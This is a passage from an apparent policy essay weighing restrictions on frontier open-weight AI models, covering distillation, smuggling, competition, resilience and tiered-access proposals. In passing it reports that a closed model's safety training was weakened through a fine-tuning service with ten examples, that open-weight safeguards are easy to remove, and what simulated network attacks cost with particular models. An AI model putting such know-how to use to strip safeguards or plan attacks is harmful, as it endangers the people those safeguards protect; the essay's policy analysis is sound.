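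Even with a complete block on American services, developers could still distill from other models. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough for this. A developer that distilled only from those models would copy abilities that were already a few months old, so the block would still protect the newest ones.

### Would restrictions push AI out of sight?

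In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights could make AI less safe. He expects that unless governments also offer a supervised alternative, people will turn to unofficial channels, providers outside Western rules and smuggled chips, and nobody will be able to check what they are doing.

None of the evidence for this comes from a restriction on weights. Gomes cites the $160 million Nvidia smuggling case, which followed limits on chips. A Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders found that 69% knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools, but those were public tools, which the companies running them can usually monitor. Gomes also points to the growth of software for running models on home computers, but that happened while the weights were free to download.

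The prediction is still plausible for models already in circulation, because one remaining copy is enough to supply everyone. It is much less plausible for weights a developer has never released, because someone would first have to steal them.

Gomes also argues that keeping a model closed doesn't stop people from removing its safeguards. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to weaken a closed model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. I think Toh and Jain (2026) answer this well in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*: a provider can detect such tampering and cut off the customer, but can do neither once someone has downloaded the weights.

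The argument about poorer countries has better support. Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. A country without such hardware can download a small model and adapt it to local needs, whereas a service it rents from abroad may become more expensive or disappear. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone.

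A rule limited to frontier weights would not affect those uses. Holding the weights of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples would take at least 13 Nvidia H100s, at a total cost of about $390,000. A government or a large company could afford that, but few farmers or schools could. The rule would do more harm if it kept developers from publishing small models distilled from their large ones, so whether it covers a small model should depend on that model's own abilities.

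### Who would gain power?

Critics also worry that the rules would leave a few companies and governments in charge of the most capable AI. The largest companies can best afford strict security, and they would help officials write the standard. A government that decided who could use frontier models could favour its allies or supporters.

Open-weight models now limit the power of closed developers. In Mozilla's ranking for September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by three points and cost 60% as much. A customer who finds a closed model too expensive can switch without losing much, and the option to switch probably holds prices down even for customers who stay.

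The concern applies much more to a ban on publishing weights than to a duty to guard them. A ban would directly remove competitors from the market. According to Mozilla, Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Requiring a company to protect weights it has already decided to keep secret removes no lawful competitor. The cost could still keep a new company from reaching the frontier, which is an argument for helping smaller developers meet the standard.

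Less openness would also make safety researchers somewhat less independent of developers. Some studies, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team, require access to weights, and researchers can study an open-weight model without asking its developer's permission. They could keep much of this benefit if developers continued to publish the weights of models below the frontier.

### Preparing society for capable models

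If dangerous abilities will spread despite the controls, governments could spend more on reducing the damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience can include faster software updates, reliable backups and better detection of disease outbreaks. These measures protect people whether an attacker stole, downloaded or distilled a model, and many would also help against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics.

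But building resilience takes time. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on the technology. Hospitals, water companies and government offices will presumably be slow to improve their defences, so a delay of several months per model is worth more to them than to a software company that can release a fix overnight. Cheap attacks make better defences more urgent. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

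### Releasing some weights and keeping others

Several proposals seek a middle ground between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Toh and Jain would sort models into three tiers. Models for learning would have limited abilities and open weights. Models for research and development would be open or restricted depending on their capabilities, and users would generally have to identify themselves. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, through a controlled service.

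A model's tier would depend on its capability, its autonomy, the field it is used in, and its purpose and safety record. The strictest result would set the tier, so a developer couldn't get a dangerous model into the open tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain want an independent body to define the tiers, which would also partly address the worry about companies writing their own rules.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose letting developers publish weights when they have credible evidence that they can control the risks. Even a very capable model could qualify, but few would today because their safeguards are so easy to remove. Licence terms don't help much either. The paper mentions allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

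Regulators would also have to decide whether the line should move. If "frontier" means the newest models, each one becomes eligible for release after a few months, even if its abilities are still dangerous. If the line is a fixed level of danger, the regulator will have to supervise many more developers as cheaper training lets them cross it. A fixed line for a few specific abilities, such as expert help with biological weapons, would be easier to defend than a general limit on how capable an open model may be.

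A purely national system would have limited effect. American rules strict enough to keep Amazon's Ergo offline would still leave people free to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months ahead of it. The United States would need China's cooperation to keep the most capable weights off the internet. China's draft export controls might let the Chinese government hold back some releases.
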